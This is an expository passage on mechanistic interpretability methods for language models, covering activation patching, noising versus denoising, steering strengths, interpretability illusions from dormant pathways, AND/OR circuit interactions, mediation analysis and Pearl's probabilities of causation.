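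Zhang and Nanda measured how much such choices affect results in real models. They compared adding random noise to the vectors of a prompt's key words, as earlier researchers had often done, with swapping those words for similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" for "The Colosseum". In GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2 small, they tested an influential claim that the model recalls facts mainly in its early-to-middle MLP layers. When they used random noise and restored five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, the effect had a clear peak around layer 16, consistent with the claim. With swapped words, the peak was two to five times lower and hardly stood out.

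The two methods also detected different heads on the name task in GPT-2 small. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average. When they measured effects by the probability of the right name, swapping words detected one of the three Name Movers and three of the four S-Inhibition heads, which keep the Name Movers from attending to the repeated name. Random noise detected no Name Movers and two S-Inhibition heads.

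The researchers suspect that the noise puts early layers into states that never occur on real text. Head 0.10 normally helps with the task by detecting that a name has appeared before. Under random noise, its usual attention pattern largely disappeared, and the head seemed to hurt performance. The evidence for this explanation is tentative, and on some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping words produced a sharper peak than noise did. But the comparison shows that a claim about where a model stores facts can depend heavily on how researchers corrupt the prompt.

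### Steering

Steering doesn't need an activation saved from a matched prompt. The researcher needs a direction, and a common way to get one is to run the model on two contrasting sets of prompts, average the activations for each set and subtract:

$$d = \mu_1 - \mu_0$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the two averages. The researcher then adds $\alpha d$ to the activation in another run, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) applies this intervention to prompts such as "The king from Paris said that", which a model normally continues with "he". Adding the average difference between the activations for female and male nouns should push the model towards "she". The direction contains everything that differs on average between the two sets, so if the sentences about women were also longer, the direction would partly represent length.

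At a strength of 1, the intervention moves an activation by the typical difference between the two sets. Suppose activations along this line average 2 for male nouns and 6 for female nouns. A strength of 1 moves an average male activation from 2 to 6, the female average. A strength of 5 moves it to 22, which may be far beyond anything the model produces on real text. Liu and Chen tried strengths from near 0 to 5. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments have multiplied a feature's value by up to 15. Success at a strength of 1 is better evidence about the model's normal processing than success at much higher strengths.

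### Three ways to be enough

The Nobel circuit shows why restoring a behaviour, inducing it and sustaining it are different achievements.

The head can restore the behaviour but not induce it. Its clean output restores "Prize" in a run on "banana Peace". If a researcher adds the same output to a run on "The weather today is", the neuron stays inactive because the word "Peace" is missing.

Steering can also induce a behaviour through a component that would not restore it under denoising. Suppose the model has another neuron that raises the score of "Prize" after "Pulitzer" and is inactive on "Nobel Peace". Raising this neuron's activation would make the model say "Prize" in almost any context. Denoising it would do nothing, because its activation is zero on both the clean and corrupted prompts. So a researcher who only steered might wrongly conclude that this neuron explains how the model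 completes "Nobel Peace".

To test whether a set of components can sustain a behaviour, the researcher runs the clean prompt and replaces the activations of everything outside the set. The components in the set still compute their outputs from the inputs they receive. The neuron that restored "Prize" by itself would fail this test, because it would receive two random words as input and stay inactive. In the denoising experiment, it needed no input because the researcher had supplied its output.

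Heimersheim and Nanda make the same comparison with path patching, a variant in which the replaced activation reaches only one chosen later component. Denoising the connections from "Nobel" to the head and from "Peace" to the neuron is enough to restore "Prize". If the researcher instead noises everything else, the completion stays intact only if the connection from the head to the neuron is also left alone. A set of components that restores a behaviour can therefore be smaller than the circuit that carries it out.

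### Damage that looks like success

The logit difference can rise because the wrong answer's logit falls, even if the right answer's logit doesn't rise. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this is a particular problem for denoising, since the model usually gives the wrong answer a high logit on the corrupted prompt, and a patch that merely damages the model lowers it.

The size of the error depends on the corrupted prompt. On "John and Mary … Mary", the model should prefer "John" about as strongly as it preferred "Mary" on the clean prompt, so the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" goes from about 3.5 to about −3.5. Now suppose a patch destroys the model's ability to tell the two names apart. The logit difference becomes 0, and the formula gives

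$$\frac{0 - (-3.5)}{3.5 - (-3.5)} = 0.5$$

The patch would seem to have restored half the behaviour. On "John and Mary … Alice", where the logit difference is already close to 0, the same damage would score about 0. Researchers can catch this error by checking each name's logit separately, because a real restoration should raise the logit of "Mary".

Steering can also change a measured behavior by damaging the model more generally. For example, if a researcher counts how often a steered model refuses requests, the count will fall when the model starts to produce nonsense. The researcher therefore also has to check that the model still gives coherent answers and can still do unrelated tasks.

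### Activations that never occur normally

Ordinary patching can push a model into an abnormal state, though less obviously than high steering strengths do. Grant and colleagues give a simple geometric example. Suppose a component outputs two numbers, and its normal activations fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both on the edge of the disc. Combining the first number from (1, 0) with the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1). Each number occurs in normal activations, but the pair never does, because it is 1.41 from the centre and so outside the disc.

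One comparison of normal and altered activations covered three common methods: shifting activations by an average difference, replacing them with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, and patching along learned directions. All three produced activations that differed measurably from normal ones, even when they changed the model's answers as intended.

Such a difference is harmless if later layers ignore the abnormal part of the activation, since the output is then the same as it would have been without that part. The difference does harm when it activates processing that the model never uses on real prompts, because the model may then give the expected answer for the wrong reason. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. Relying on such processing undermines a claim to have found the model's own mechanism, but not the weaker claim that a direction can control the output.

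### Activating a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed how patching along a direction can produce this kind of misleading success. Such a patch leaves most of an activation alone and changes only its value along one line. If $v$ is a direction of length 1, patching from prompt A into prompt B gives

$$a_B' = a_B + (v \cdot a_A - v \cdot a_B)\,v$$

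For the patch to change the output, the two prompts must have different values along $v$, and later layers must respond to changes along $v$. In a direction that the model really uses, both are true for the same reason. Makelov and colleagues pointed out that a direction can also have these properties for unrelated reasons. It can combine a "disconnected" component, which varies between the prompts but doesn't affect the output, with a "dormant" component, which could affect the output but never varies.

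They demonstrate this with a tiny network that copies its input. It turns a number $x$ into three hidden values, $(x, 0, x)$, and computes its output as 0 times the first value plus 2 times the second plus 1 times the third. The third value carries the signal. The first is disconnected because it is multiplied by 0, and the second is dormant because it is always 0.

The hidden values are $(5, 0, 5)$ on an input of 5 and $(1, 0, 1)$ on an input of 1. Patching from the first input into the second along $v = (1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, the direction halfway between the first two values, adds $(2, 2, 0)$ and gives $(3, 2, 1)$. The output is then $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, so the network behaves as if its input had been 5, although the third value, which carries the signal, has not changed. The output changed because the patch used the difference in the first value to move the second value away from 0 for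 the first time.

Makelov and colleagues then looked for this effect in GPT-2 small. They used pairs of prompts that had the same names and the same correct answer but introduced the names in the opposite order, as in "Mary and John … John" and "John and Mary … John". The S-Inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on the position of the repeated name, and the Name Movers use this information to attend to the other name. Wang and colleagues had found that the layer 8 MLP, which sits between these two groups of heads, contributes almost nothing to the task.

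Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find a direction for the position. This method adjusts a direction by gradient descent until patching along it changes the model's answer as intended. They ran the search once on the hidden values inside that MLP layer and once on the residual stream after layer 8. The MLP layer computes 3,072 hidden values and turns them into the 768 numbers it adds to the stream, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden space don't affect the layer's output. In the residual stream, they treated the directions that the three Name Movers don't read as disconnected.

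The table gives the average fall in the logit difference. On average, a fall of 100% means the two names have equal logits, and a larger fall means the wrong name has the higher logit.

| Patched activity | Inside the MLP layer | In the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |

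In the residual stream, all three patches had similar effects. In the MLP layer, patching the learned direction cut the logit difference by almost half, while patching the whole layer slightly increased it. Removing the part of the direction that could not affect the output on its own also eliminated most of the direction's effect. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the direction only seems to represent the position, and called the result an interpretability illusion.

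They considered another explanation, that the layer contains two real signals about the position that normally cancel each other out, and a patch along one direction separates them. They thought this less likely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. Their argument also implies that almost every MLP layer between two communicating components contains such a direction, and it would be surprising if all those layers took part in the task.

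### Was it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had helped to develop distributed alignment search, reject the label in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argue that real representations also vary in ways that later layers ignore, so a direction with a disconnected part is just a fact about a network's geometry. To support this, they apply the test of removing the disconnected part to the tiny network's third value, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into a disconnected part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Patching from 5 into 1 using only the remainder gives an output of 1.8 rather than 5, so the test would reject the one direction that is clearly genuine.

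In this calculation, the remainder has a length of about 0.45. Makelov and colleagues describe patching along the line that the remainder defines, which requires a direction of length 1. Rescaling the remainder to length 1 changes the output from 1.8 to 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the problem worse, but the calculation shows the opposite. The rescaled test doesn't support Makelov and colleagues either, because the misleading direction also passes it. Its remainder lies along the same line, so the patch is identical and the output is again 5. In this network, the test either rejects the genuine direction or accepts both directions, so it cannot be a general criterion for illusions.

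The result for GPT-2 small doesn't depend on this test. Patching the whole MLP layer transfers everything the layer registers about the order of the names, and it moved the model slightly the wrong way. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how one direction can still have a large effect. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the activations on the two prompts, and let $w$ be the gradient, which gives the output's sensitivity to a small change in each part of the activation. For small changes, patching along a direction $d$ of length 1 has the effect

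$$e(d) = (d \cdot w)(d \cdot \Delta)$$

while patching the whole activation has the effect $w \cdot \Delta$. If a researcher divides the activation into perpendicular directions, their separate effects add up to the effect of the whole. One direction can therefore exceed the whole only if the others add up to a negative number.

In their simplest example, the prompts differ only in the first of two values, $\Delta = (1, 0)$, and the output depends only on the second, $w = (0, 1)$. Patching the whole activation has no effect. Patching along the diagonal has an effect of 0.5 because it moves the second value by 0.5, even though the prompts don't differ there. Patching along the perpendicular diagonal moves the second value by the same amount in the other direction, so its effect is −0.5. The second patch would undo the change introduced by the first, so the example contains no opposing mechanisms.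 This supports Makelov and colleagues' doubts that such effects come from two real signals that cancel out.

Wu and colleagues also object to using the logit difference as the measure, because it can halve while the model's behaviour barely changes, for example if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. The direction in the MLP layer changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the direction in the residual stream, and they would read 4.2% as a failure to find anything. But GPT-2 small starts with a much stronger preference on this task, and a 46.7% fall in the logit difference cuts the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. A single component with that much influence would matter, because several of them together could change the answer. Still, a researcher who counted changed answers would not have been misled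 by this direction.

Wu and colleagues' criticism is stronger for the second experiment, which changed facts that GPT-2 XL recalls, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands. Makelov and colleagues trained and tested each direction on the same single pair of facts. As Wu and colleagues say, a direction fitted this way might mean only "give the other answer", and it would probably not work on other facts. The name-task experiment doesn't have this weakness, because it tested directions on new names, objects and sentence templates.

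Makelov and colleagues are therefore right that the direction in the MLP layer is not evidence that GPT-2 small represents the names' order there. Wu and colleagues are also right that a direction isn't invalid just because part of it is disconnected, and that two case studies, one of them weak, don't show that the problem is common.

### How common is the problem?

Tanyel and Ayvaz propose comparing every learned direction with patching the whole activation, since that involves no training. They tested 14 models with up to 32 billion parameters, patching the last residual-stream vector before the output. Patching the whole activation there has exactly the same effect as switching the prompt. On almost all tasks, directions from distributed alignment search had a larger effect than patching the whole activation. In one small Qwen model on a film-review task, the direction's effect was three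 times that of the whole-activation patch.

The usual training objective rewards a direction for making the intended answer more probable, without limit. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained the directions to match the effect of switching the prompt, most of the excess disappeared. A large effect therefore partly reflects what the researchers optimised for. Even Makelov and colleagues' good direction in the residual stream is somewhat inflated compared with the whole activation, with an effect of 140.7% against 123.6%. But this comparison doesn't expose every false success, since in the tiny network the misleading direction and the whole activation both give an output of exactly 5.

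Liu and Chen built hidden pathways into four models with up to 7 billion parameters. Each pathway activates only when its input exceeds the highest value that any of the test prompts produces, so the models behave normally on those prompts. Liu and Chen can switch the pathways off to see which interventions depended on them. With the pathways in place, they ran distributed alignment search on the task of choosing "he" or "she". The pathways supplied more than half of the margin in 81% to 100% of the successful patches, except for a type of pathway designed to keep every neuron within its normal range.

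On the same task, two standard measures of how far a patched activation is from normal did worse than guessing at detecting these cases, because the interventions that succeeded through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to normal activations than the others. Liu and Chen had more success with a test on later layers. They forced each neuron there to stay within the range it has in normal runs that give the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. This usually identified the false successes when individual neurons had left their normal range, but it was much less reliable when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

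These experiments show that an optimised direction will often use a hidden pathway if one is available, but not how often models have such pathways without anyone planting them. In unmodified GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, Liu and Chen's test flagged at most 0.8% of successful interventions. In an unmodified 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, it flagged about 30% of successes on a grammar task, but only when the researchers excluded the directions most likely to carry the genuine signal from the search.

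The low figure for GPT-2 small doesn't contradict Makelov and colleagues, because Liu and Chen intervened on the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues expected fewer illusions there, so they advised researchers to search it. How often illusions occur inside the MLP layers of unmodified models is still unclear.

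## Why can the two kinds of test disagree?

Noising tests a component during a run on the clean prompt, while denoising tests it during a run on the corrupted prompt. If the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing, the two tests can give different results without either being wrong.

### AND and OR

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with a component C that receives input from two others, A and B. In their example, A and B each have either a clean or a corrupted activation, and a logical rule determines whether C produces the behaviour.

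| A | B | Behaviour if C = A AND B | Behaviour if C = A OR B |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | yes | yes |
| clean | corrupted | no | yes |
| corrupted | clean | no | yes |
| corrupted | corrupted | no | no |

Noising starts in the top row. Corrupting A leads to the third row, where the behaviour stops under AND but continues under OR because B is still clean. Corrupting B leads to the second row, with the same results. So noising finds both inputs of an AND and neither input of an OR.

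Denoising starts in the bottom row, with both inputs corrupted. Restoring A leads to the second row, where the behaviour returns under OR but is still absent under AND because B is still corrupted. Restoring B alone has the same results, so denoising finds both inputs of an OR and neither input of an AND. Under either rule, denoising C itself restores the behaviour and noising it removes the behaviour, since C's activation already contains the result.

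An AND occurs when one component can use another's output only in combination with something else, as with the neuron in the Nobel circuit that needs both words. An OR occurs when either of two components is enough on its own, as with some backup heads.

Noising A and denoising B both produce the combination in the third row. If A and B carry everything that differs between the two prompts, the two experiments put the network in the same state, so A is needed if and only if B alone is not enough.

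### Contributions that add up

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, add a third rule, ADDER, in which each input contributes its own amount to C. They built all three rules into a tiny transformer with two attention heads. Each head outputs 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, except that the second head outputs 1.5 in the ADDER version. The model adds the two outputs to get $x$ and then applies one of three functions, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0:

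$$\text{AND: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x-1), \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x), \qquad \text{ADDER: } \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$$

| Intact heads | AND | OR | ADDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1 | 1 | 2.5 |
| First only | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second only | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under ADDER, removing or restoring either head always changes the output, so both noising and denoising find both heads.

Chen and colleagues studied programs that search a model for circuits automatically, most of which rely on noising. One kind, called greedy search, corrupts one connection at a time and leaves it corrupted if the output barely changes. At an OR, corrupting the first input has little effect because the second still works. Corrupting the second as well changes the output a lot, so the program keeps that connection. It therefore reports only one of the two inputs, and which one depends on the order of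 the search. Another kind uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others are intact, and it misses both inputs.

Their remedy is to run the same search with noising and with denoising, then compare the two lists of connections. They classify a connection as AND if only noising finds it, as OR if only denoising finds it, and as ADDER if both do. To get a single circuit with all three types, they combine the results of both searches into one score for each connection.

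The classification works only if the two lists are about the same length. If the noising list is much longer, it will include weaker ADDER connections that the denoising list leaves out, and these will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues checked their classification on the name task in GPT-2 small by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one, while removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one. Removing one OR connection did little damage, but this is largely because a connection counts as OR only if it isn't on the noising list.

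They then compared circuits of equal size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on the name task and two others. One was to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, and the other was to choose between words such as "themselves" and "herself". Removing the combined circuit damaged the model's performance more than removing a circuit found by noising alone, which suggests that fewer alternative routes remained. When each circuit ran on its own, the combined circuit performed about as well as the noising circuit, and the denoising circuit performed worse.

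The combined search also found more consistent circuits across 30 random seeds. For circuits of 1,000 connections on the name task, two noising circuits from a greedy search differed in about 22 more connections, on average, than two combined circuits did. This difference was about 90 connections for a search that learns which connections to keep by gradient descent, and about 5 for the gradient-estimate method, which depends much less on the seed.

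In the name circuit, the AND connections into a component usually came from heads with different functions. For example, an induction head received input from heads that detect repeated names and from heads that attend to the previous word. OR connections mostly came from heads with the same function, such as several induction heads feeding one S-Inhibition head. The proportions of the three types depended on the search method. Greedy search found nearly equal numbers, while gradient-descent search found far more ADDER connections, so these counts don't show how common each type is in GPT-2 small. Chen and colleagues describe their contribution as mainly theoretical, because the combined circuit is no better than existing ones at reproducing the model's behaviour.

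### The same components with a different threshold

Real components output numbers, and the same two components can look like an AND or an OR depending on how high a score the behaviour requires. Suppose two components each contribute +1 to a score on the clean prompt and −0.5 on the corrupted prompt. The behaviour occurs if their total contribution plus a constant $b$ is positive, where $b$ is the contribution from the rest of the network.

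| State of the two components | Score with $b = 0$ | Score with $b = -1.2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Both clean | 2 | 0.8 |
| One clean, one corrupted | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| Both corrupted | −1 | −2.2 |

With $b = 0$, denoising one component raises the score from −1 to 0.5, which restores the behaviour. Noising one component lowers the score from 2 to 0.5, which doesn't stop the behaviour. So each component is enough to restore the behaviour but not needed to maintain it.

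With $b = -1.2$, each component is necessary but not sufficient. Denoising one component raises the score only to −0.7, so the behaviour stays absent. Noising one lowers the score from 0.8 to −0.7, so the behaviour stops.

The components do the same thing in both cases, and every patch changes the score by 1.5; only the threshold has moved. The pair behaves like an OR for any $b$ between −0.5 and 1, and like an AND for any $b$ between −2 and −0.5. Outside −2 to 1, the behaviour occurs on both prompts or on neither. A researcher who records only whether the behaviour occurs could conclude that the components depend on each other, even though their contributions add up independently.

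### Patching and ablation measure different quantities

A similar mismatch can arise between patching a component and removing it. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, analyses models in which the components' contributions add up to a score, and the sign of the score determines the model's decision. Let $c_i(x)$ be the contribution of component $i$ on prompt $x$. Patching the component from prompt $x_A$ into prompt $x_B$, and ablating it on $x_B$, change the score by

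$$\text{patching: } c_i(x_A) - c_i(x_B), \qquad \text{ablation: } -c_i(x_B)$$

The effect of patching depends on the difference between the component's contributions on the two prompts, while the effect of ablation depends on its contribution on one of them, so either effect can be large when the other is zero. A component that contributes 5 on both prompts has no effect when patched, but ablating it lowers the score by 5. A component that contributes 3 on $x_A$ and 0 on $x_B$ raises the score by 3 when patched into $x_B$, but ablating it on $x_B$ has no effect.

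The two-component example with $b = 0$ is a case of a construction Khemais uses to prove that the two tests can disagree about a decision. On the corrupted prompt, the score is −1. Patching in the clean activation of either component alone raises the score to 0.5 and reverses the decision. Ablating either component alone removes its contribution of −0.5, which raises the score only to −0.5 and leaves the decision unchanged, so neither component is necessary for the decision.

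Khemais attributes the disagreement to redundancy, because the other component still supports the decision after the ablation. The size of the intervention also matters. Replacing −0.5 with 0 moves the component only a third of the way to its value on the clean prompt.

Khemais's ablations edit the model's weights, whereas most researchers change activations. For a single component, the two methods are mathematically equivalent if they remove the same directions. In tests on trained networks, their outputs differed by less than 0.00001 logits, which is rounding error.

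Khemais also found the mismatch in a small transformer trained to look up a key in a list and return its value. A marker in each prompt indicated whether to use the displayed key as is or decode it first. Patching the output of the first layer's MLP between the two kinds of prompt flipped the model's answer in 85% of cases. Ablating the same component left 57% of answers correct on the kind of prompt that had received the patch. Almost all the wrong answers were what the model would give if it skipped the decoding, so the ablation had removed the decoding but left the lookup intact. Khemais describes the component as far from necessary. That seems too strong when 43% of the answers became wrong, and a yes-or-no verdict doesn't suit a result like this.

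The theorem assumes that changing one component leaves the contributions of the others unchanged. In a transformer, ablating a head changes the input to the MLP in its own layer and to every later layer. Khemais measured this interaction for 39 combinations of ablated components in five small networks. The additive model predicted the ablated network's answers less often when the interaction was larger, with a rank correlation of −0.83.

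### When the effect depends on the rest of the network

Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, measure this dependence directly. They use mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate variable. Here the cause is the change from a corrupted prompt $a'$ to a clean prompt $a$, the intermediate variable is a component's activation $M$, and the outcome $Y$ is the logit difference. The natural indirect effect is

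$$\mathrm{NIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(a, M(a))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y(a, M(a'))\big]$$

The first term is the average score in an ordinary clean run. The second is the average score in a clean run where the component has its corrupted activation. Noising therefore estimates the natural indirect effect. Denoising estimates a different quantity, the pure indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{PIE} = \mathbb{E}\big[Y(a', M(a))\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[Y(a', M(a'))\big]$$

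Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of the natural indirect effect keeps the rest of the system in its baseline state, so it corresponds to what Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues call the pure indirect effect.

The difference between the two effects is the interaction. Writing $Y(a)$ and $Y(a')$ for the scores in the two ordinary runs, and leaving out the averages, it is

$$\mathrm{INT} = \mathrm{NIE} - \mathrm{PIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')) - Y(a', M(a)) + Y(a')$$

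If the score is 1 when the behaviour occurs and 0 when it doesn't, the interaction for either input of an AND is $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$. For an OR, it is $1 - 1 - 1 + 0 = -1$, and for contributions that add up, it is 0. In the two-component example with $b = 0$, the scores give $2 - 0.5 - 0.5 - 1 = 0$. Recording only whether the behaviour occurs changes the interaction to $-1$ with $b = 0$ and $+1$ with $b = -1.2$. So part of a measured interaction can come from the choice of measure.

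Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues prove that the interaction has an upper limit:

$$|\mathrm{INT}| \le \|\delta_M\| \, \|\delta_B\| \, \max \|\nabla^2 \Psi\|$$

Here $\delta_M$ is how much changing the prompt alters the component's output, and $\delta_B$ is how much it alters everything that bypasses the component, such as the rest of the residual stream. $\Psi$ is the function that later layers compute from the stream, and the last factor measures how much $\Psi$ curves between the states the experiments compare. If the later layers respond linearly, the interaction is zero however different the prompts are.

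When the prompts are similar, the first two factors are small, so noising and denoising should give similar results. To test this, the researchers ranked the attention heads of GPT-2 small once by noising effect and once by denoising effect. When the two prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural, the rankings had a correlation of 0.996. On the name task, the correlation was 0.919 when the corruption swapped names within the prompt, but only 0.509 when it replaced them all with three unrelated names. With the unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.15 in GPT-2 medium, a larger version of the model.

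The heads of the name circuit illustrate this disagreement. The table gives average effects over 1,000 pairs of prompts in GPT-2 small. In each pair, the corrupted prompt contained three unrelated names. A positive effect means the head's clean activation raises the logit difference.

| Head | Role | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name Mover | 2.575 | 0.294 | −2.281 |
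| 9.6 | Name Mover | 1.085 | −0.473 | −1.558 |
| 5.5 | Induction | 0.020 | 1.082 | 1.062 |
| 7.9 | S-Inhibition | 0.197 | 0.991 | 0.794 |

A Name Mover's clean activation contains the right name, so patching it into a run on unrelated names raises that name's score. But in the clean run, replacing head 9.9 lowers the model's score only slightly, and replacing head 9.6 raises it.

Head 5.5 shows the opposite pattern. It supplies information about which name has already appeared, and the S-Inhibition heads use this to direct the Name Movers. Patching its clean activation into the corrupted run has almost no effect, probably partly because the right name isn't in the corrupted prompt, so the Name Movers couldn't copy it even if they attended to the right position.

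As a result, each direction misses a different part of the circuit. Denoising ranks the three Name Movers 1st, 2nd and 3rd of the model's 144 heads, while noising ranks them 12th, 142nd and 10th. The circuit also has nine heads that detect repeated names or help pass on that information. Noising ranks all nine in the top 26, the size of the published circuit, but denoising ranks only one of them there. These rankings use effects averaged over prompts, and for 22 of the 26 heads in the circuit, the denoising effect's standard deviation across prompts was larger than its average.

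The two directions can agree and still miss parts of the mechanism. When the corruption swapped names within the prompt, the rankings mostly agreed, but noising ranked all four induction heads outside the top 26. A name still repeats after the swap, so the comparison hides much of the processing that detects the repetition.

The sign of an interaction also doesn't identify its cause. The four backup heads that behave much like Name Movers all have negative interactions, as the inputs of an OR would. If they were compensating for the loss of the Name Movers, noising them should have a larger effect after the Name Movers are ablated. But for three of the four, ablating all the Name Movers changed the effect by at most 0.02. A different backup head, 10.2, had an overall interaction close to zero, yet the same ablation raised its noising effect from 0.05 to 0.31.

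The effect of a whole group of components can also depend on the state of the others. Replacing the activations of all 26 heads in the circuit with corrupted ones lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but replacing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit helped the model when the circuit was intact, since replacing them alone lowered the logit difference by 1.44. Once the circuit had been replaced, they pushed the model towards the wrong name, and replacing them as well raised the logit difference by 1.08.

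### Moving a head's state into another prompt

A component can even be needed on one prompt and have no specific effect on a closely matched one. The clock-time experiment, in which Quirke tried to make a Qwen model add instead of subtract, was part of a larger test of claims about attention heads. It covered three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters (Qwen, Llama and Mistral) and five kinds of question: arithmetic, comparing numbers, properties of digits, dates, and clock times. Quirke collected four kinds of evidence:

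1. *Necessity*: zeroing the heads' outputs damages one kind of question more than the others.
2. *Decodability*: a simple classifier can identify the kind of question, or the requested operation, from the heads' activations.
3. *Repair*: after the heads have been zeroed, restoring their normal activations on the same prompt undoes the damage.
4. *Transfer*: activations from a prompt that asks for one operation make the model perform that operation on a prompt that asks for another.

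Quirke studied 18 combinations of model and question type, including factual questions as a comparison. In 13 of them, Quirke found a set of five heads whose removal clearly damaged performance on the target questions more than on the others. Classifiers identified the kind of question from the selected heads' activations with 76% to 93% accuracy. Quirke ran the transfer test with all its controls in about 8 of the 15 combinations that involved computation.

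One control used a source prompt that asked for the same operation as the target prompt but looked different. A patch from this prompt cannot change the operation, so any effect must come from something else in the activation. A second control used a source prompt with the same answer but a different operation, to detect patches that only promote a particular answer. A third inserted the target prompt's own activation, to check that patching itself did not disrupt the model. To pass, a transfer had to outperform the controls and change which answer the model ranked first.

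Zeroing the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right answer to clock-time questions by 1.875, making that answer about 6.5 times less probable. The largest drop for any other kind of question was 0.486. When Quirke transferred the leading head's activation, the log-probability of the addition answer rose by 1.209, compared with 1.338 in the control that kept the operation the same. Scores for irrelevant and impossible answers also rose, so the patch seems to have transferred the general context of the source prompt.

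Transferring the activations of other heads had almost no effect. When Quirke restored a head that Llama needs for questions about digits on the same prompt, this repaired all of the damage, but transferring the head's activation changed the log-probability of the source prompt's answer by only 0.001. A head that Mistral needs for dates gave the same two results. Quirke reports eight heads or sets of heads that repaired most or all of the damage when restored at the prompt's positions, but none of them passed the transfer test.

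In the repair test, the rest of the network is processing the same prompt that produced the restored activation, while in the transfer test it is processing a prompt for a different task. The heads may carry part of the operation and need matching activity elsewhere in the network, as one input to an AND gate needs the other, or they may not carry the operation at all. Quirke's results don't distinguish between these explanations.

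Quirke also looked for the operation outside individual heads, in Qwen's residual stream. On problems of the form $(a \pm b) \times c$, a classifier could easily tell from one direction in the stream whether the inner operation was addition or subtraction. Adding this direction produced the other operation's answer in 0 of 32 attempts to switch addition to subtraction and 0 of 32 attempts to switch subtraction to addition. The same happened for $(a \pm b) + c$. With 32 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 11%. For one of the two switches on the multiplication problems, the intervention barely changed the output, so that failure is weaker evidence.

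A failed transfer is informative only if the method can detect a transferable state when there is one. Quirke trained a tiny transformer to add and subtract single digits, using three random seeds. With one seed, the model stored the requested operation in a compact form, and the intervention switched the operation in 94% of cases, compared with 33% for the best random control. The other two seeds produced no compact state, so they couldn't be used to test the method.

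In the full-sized Qwen model, Quirke used a function vector, which is a direction averaged from examples of a task that can get the model to perform that task. Adding the vector to prompts that didn't specify a task raised the success rate from 27% to 80%, but it never worked when the prompt explicitly asked for the opposite task. Quirke had no example of an attention head in a full-sized model that could override an explicit instruction, so the failed transfers don't rule out a transferable state elsewhere in these models.

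## How are "necessary" and "sufficient" measured when effects come in degrees?

Most interventions on networks have partial effects, like Khemais's ablation, which left 57% of the answers correct. A claim about necessity or sufficiency therefore needs a quantity, such as the share of answers that change, and a population of prompts on which to measure it. Researchers also have to choose a threshold at which the mechanism counts as necessary or sufficient.

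An average score can hide how an effect is spread over the prompts. Suppose a model's logit difference is 3.5 on every prompt, and an ablation lowers it by 1 on average. If the ablation lowers it by 1 on every prompt, no answer changes. If it lowers it by 10 on a tenth of the prompts and has no effect on the rest, a tenth of the answers become wrong.

### Pearl's three probabilities

The most widely used definitions of degrees of necessity and sufficiency come from a legal problem. Courts commonly find for a plaintiff if the defendant's action more likely than not caused the damage. In *Probabilities of causation*, Pearl (1999) formally defined the probability that one event was a necessary cause of another, a sufficient cause, or both.

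To apply his definitions to a network, suppose that a model sometimes answers factual questions falsely and that researchers suspect a particular feature. Let $x$ mean that the feature is active on a prompt and $x'$ that it is silent. Let $y$ mean that the answer is false and $y'$ that it is true. A subscript marks an intervention, so $y_x$ means that the answer is false when the researchers switch the feature on, and $y'_{x'}$ means that it is true when they switch the feature off. The three probabilities are

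$$\mathrm{PN} = P(y'_{x'} \mid x, y), \qquad \mathrm{PS} = P(y_x \mid x', y'), \qquad \mathrm{PNS} = P(y_x,\, y'_{x'})$$

Among prompts where the feature is active and the answer is false, the probability of necessity (PN) is the share on which the answer would have been true with the feature off. Among prompts where the feature is inactive and the answer is true, the probability of sufficiency (PS) is the share on which the answer would have been false with the feature on. The probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) is the share of all prompts on which the answer would be false with the feature on and true with it off.

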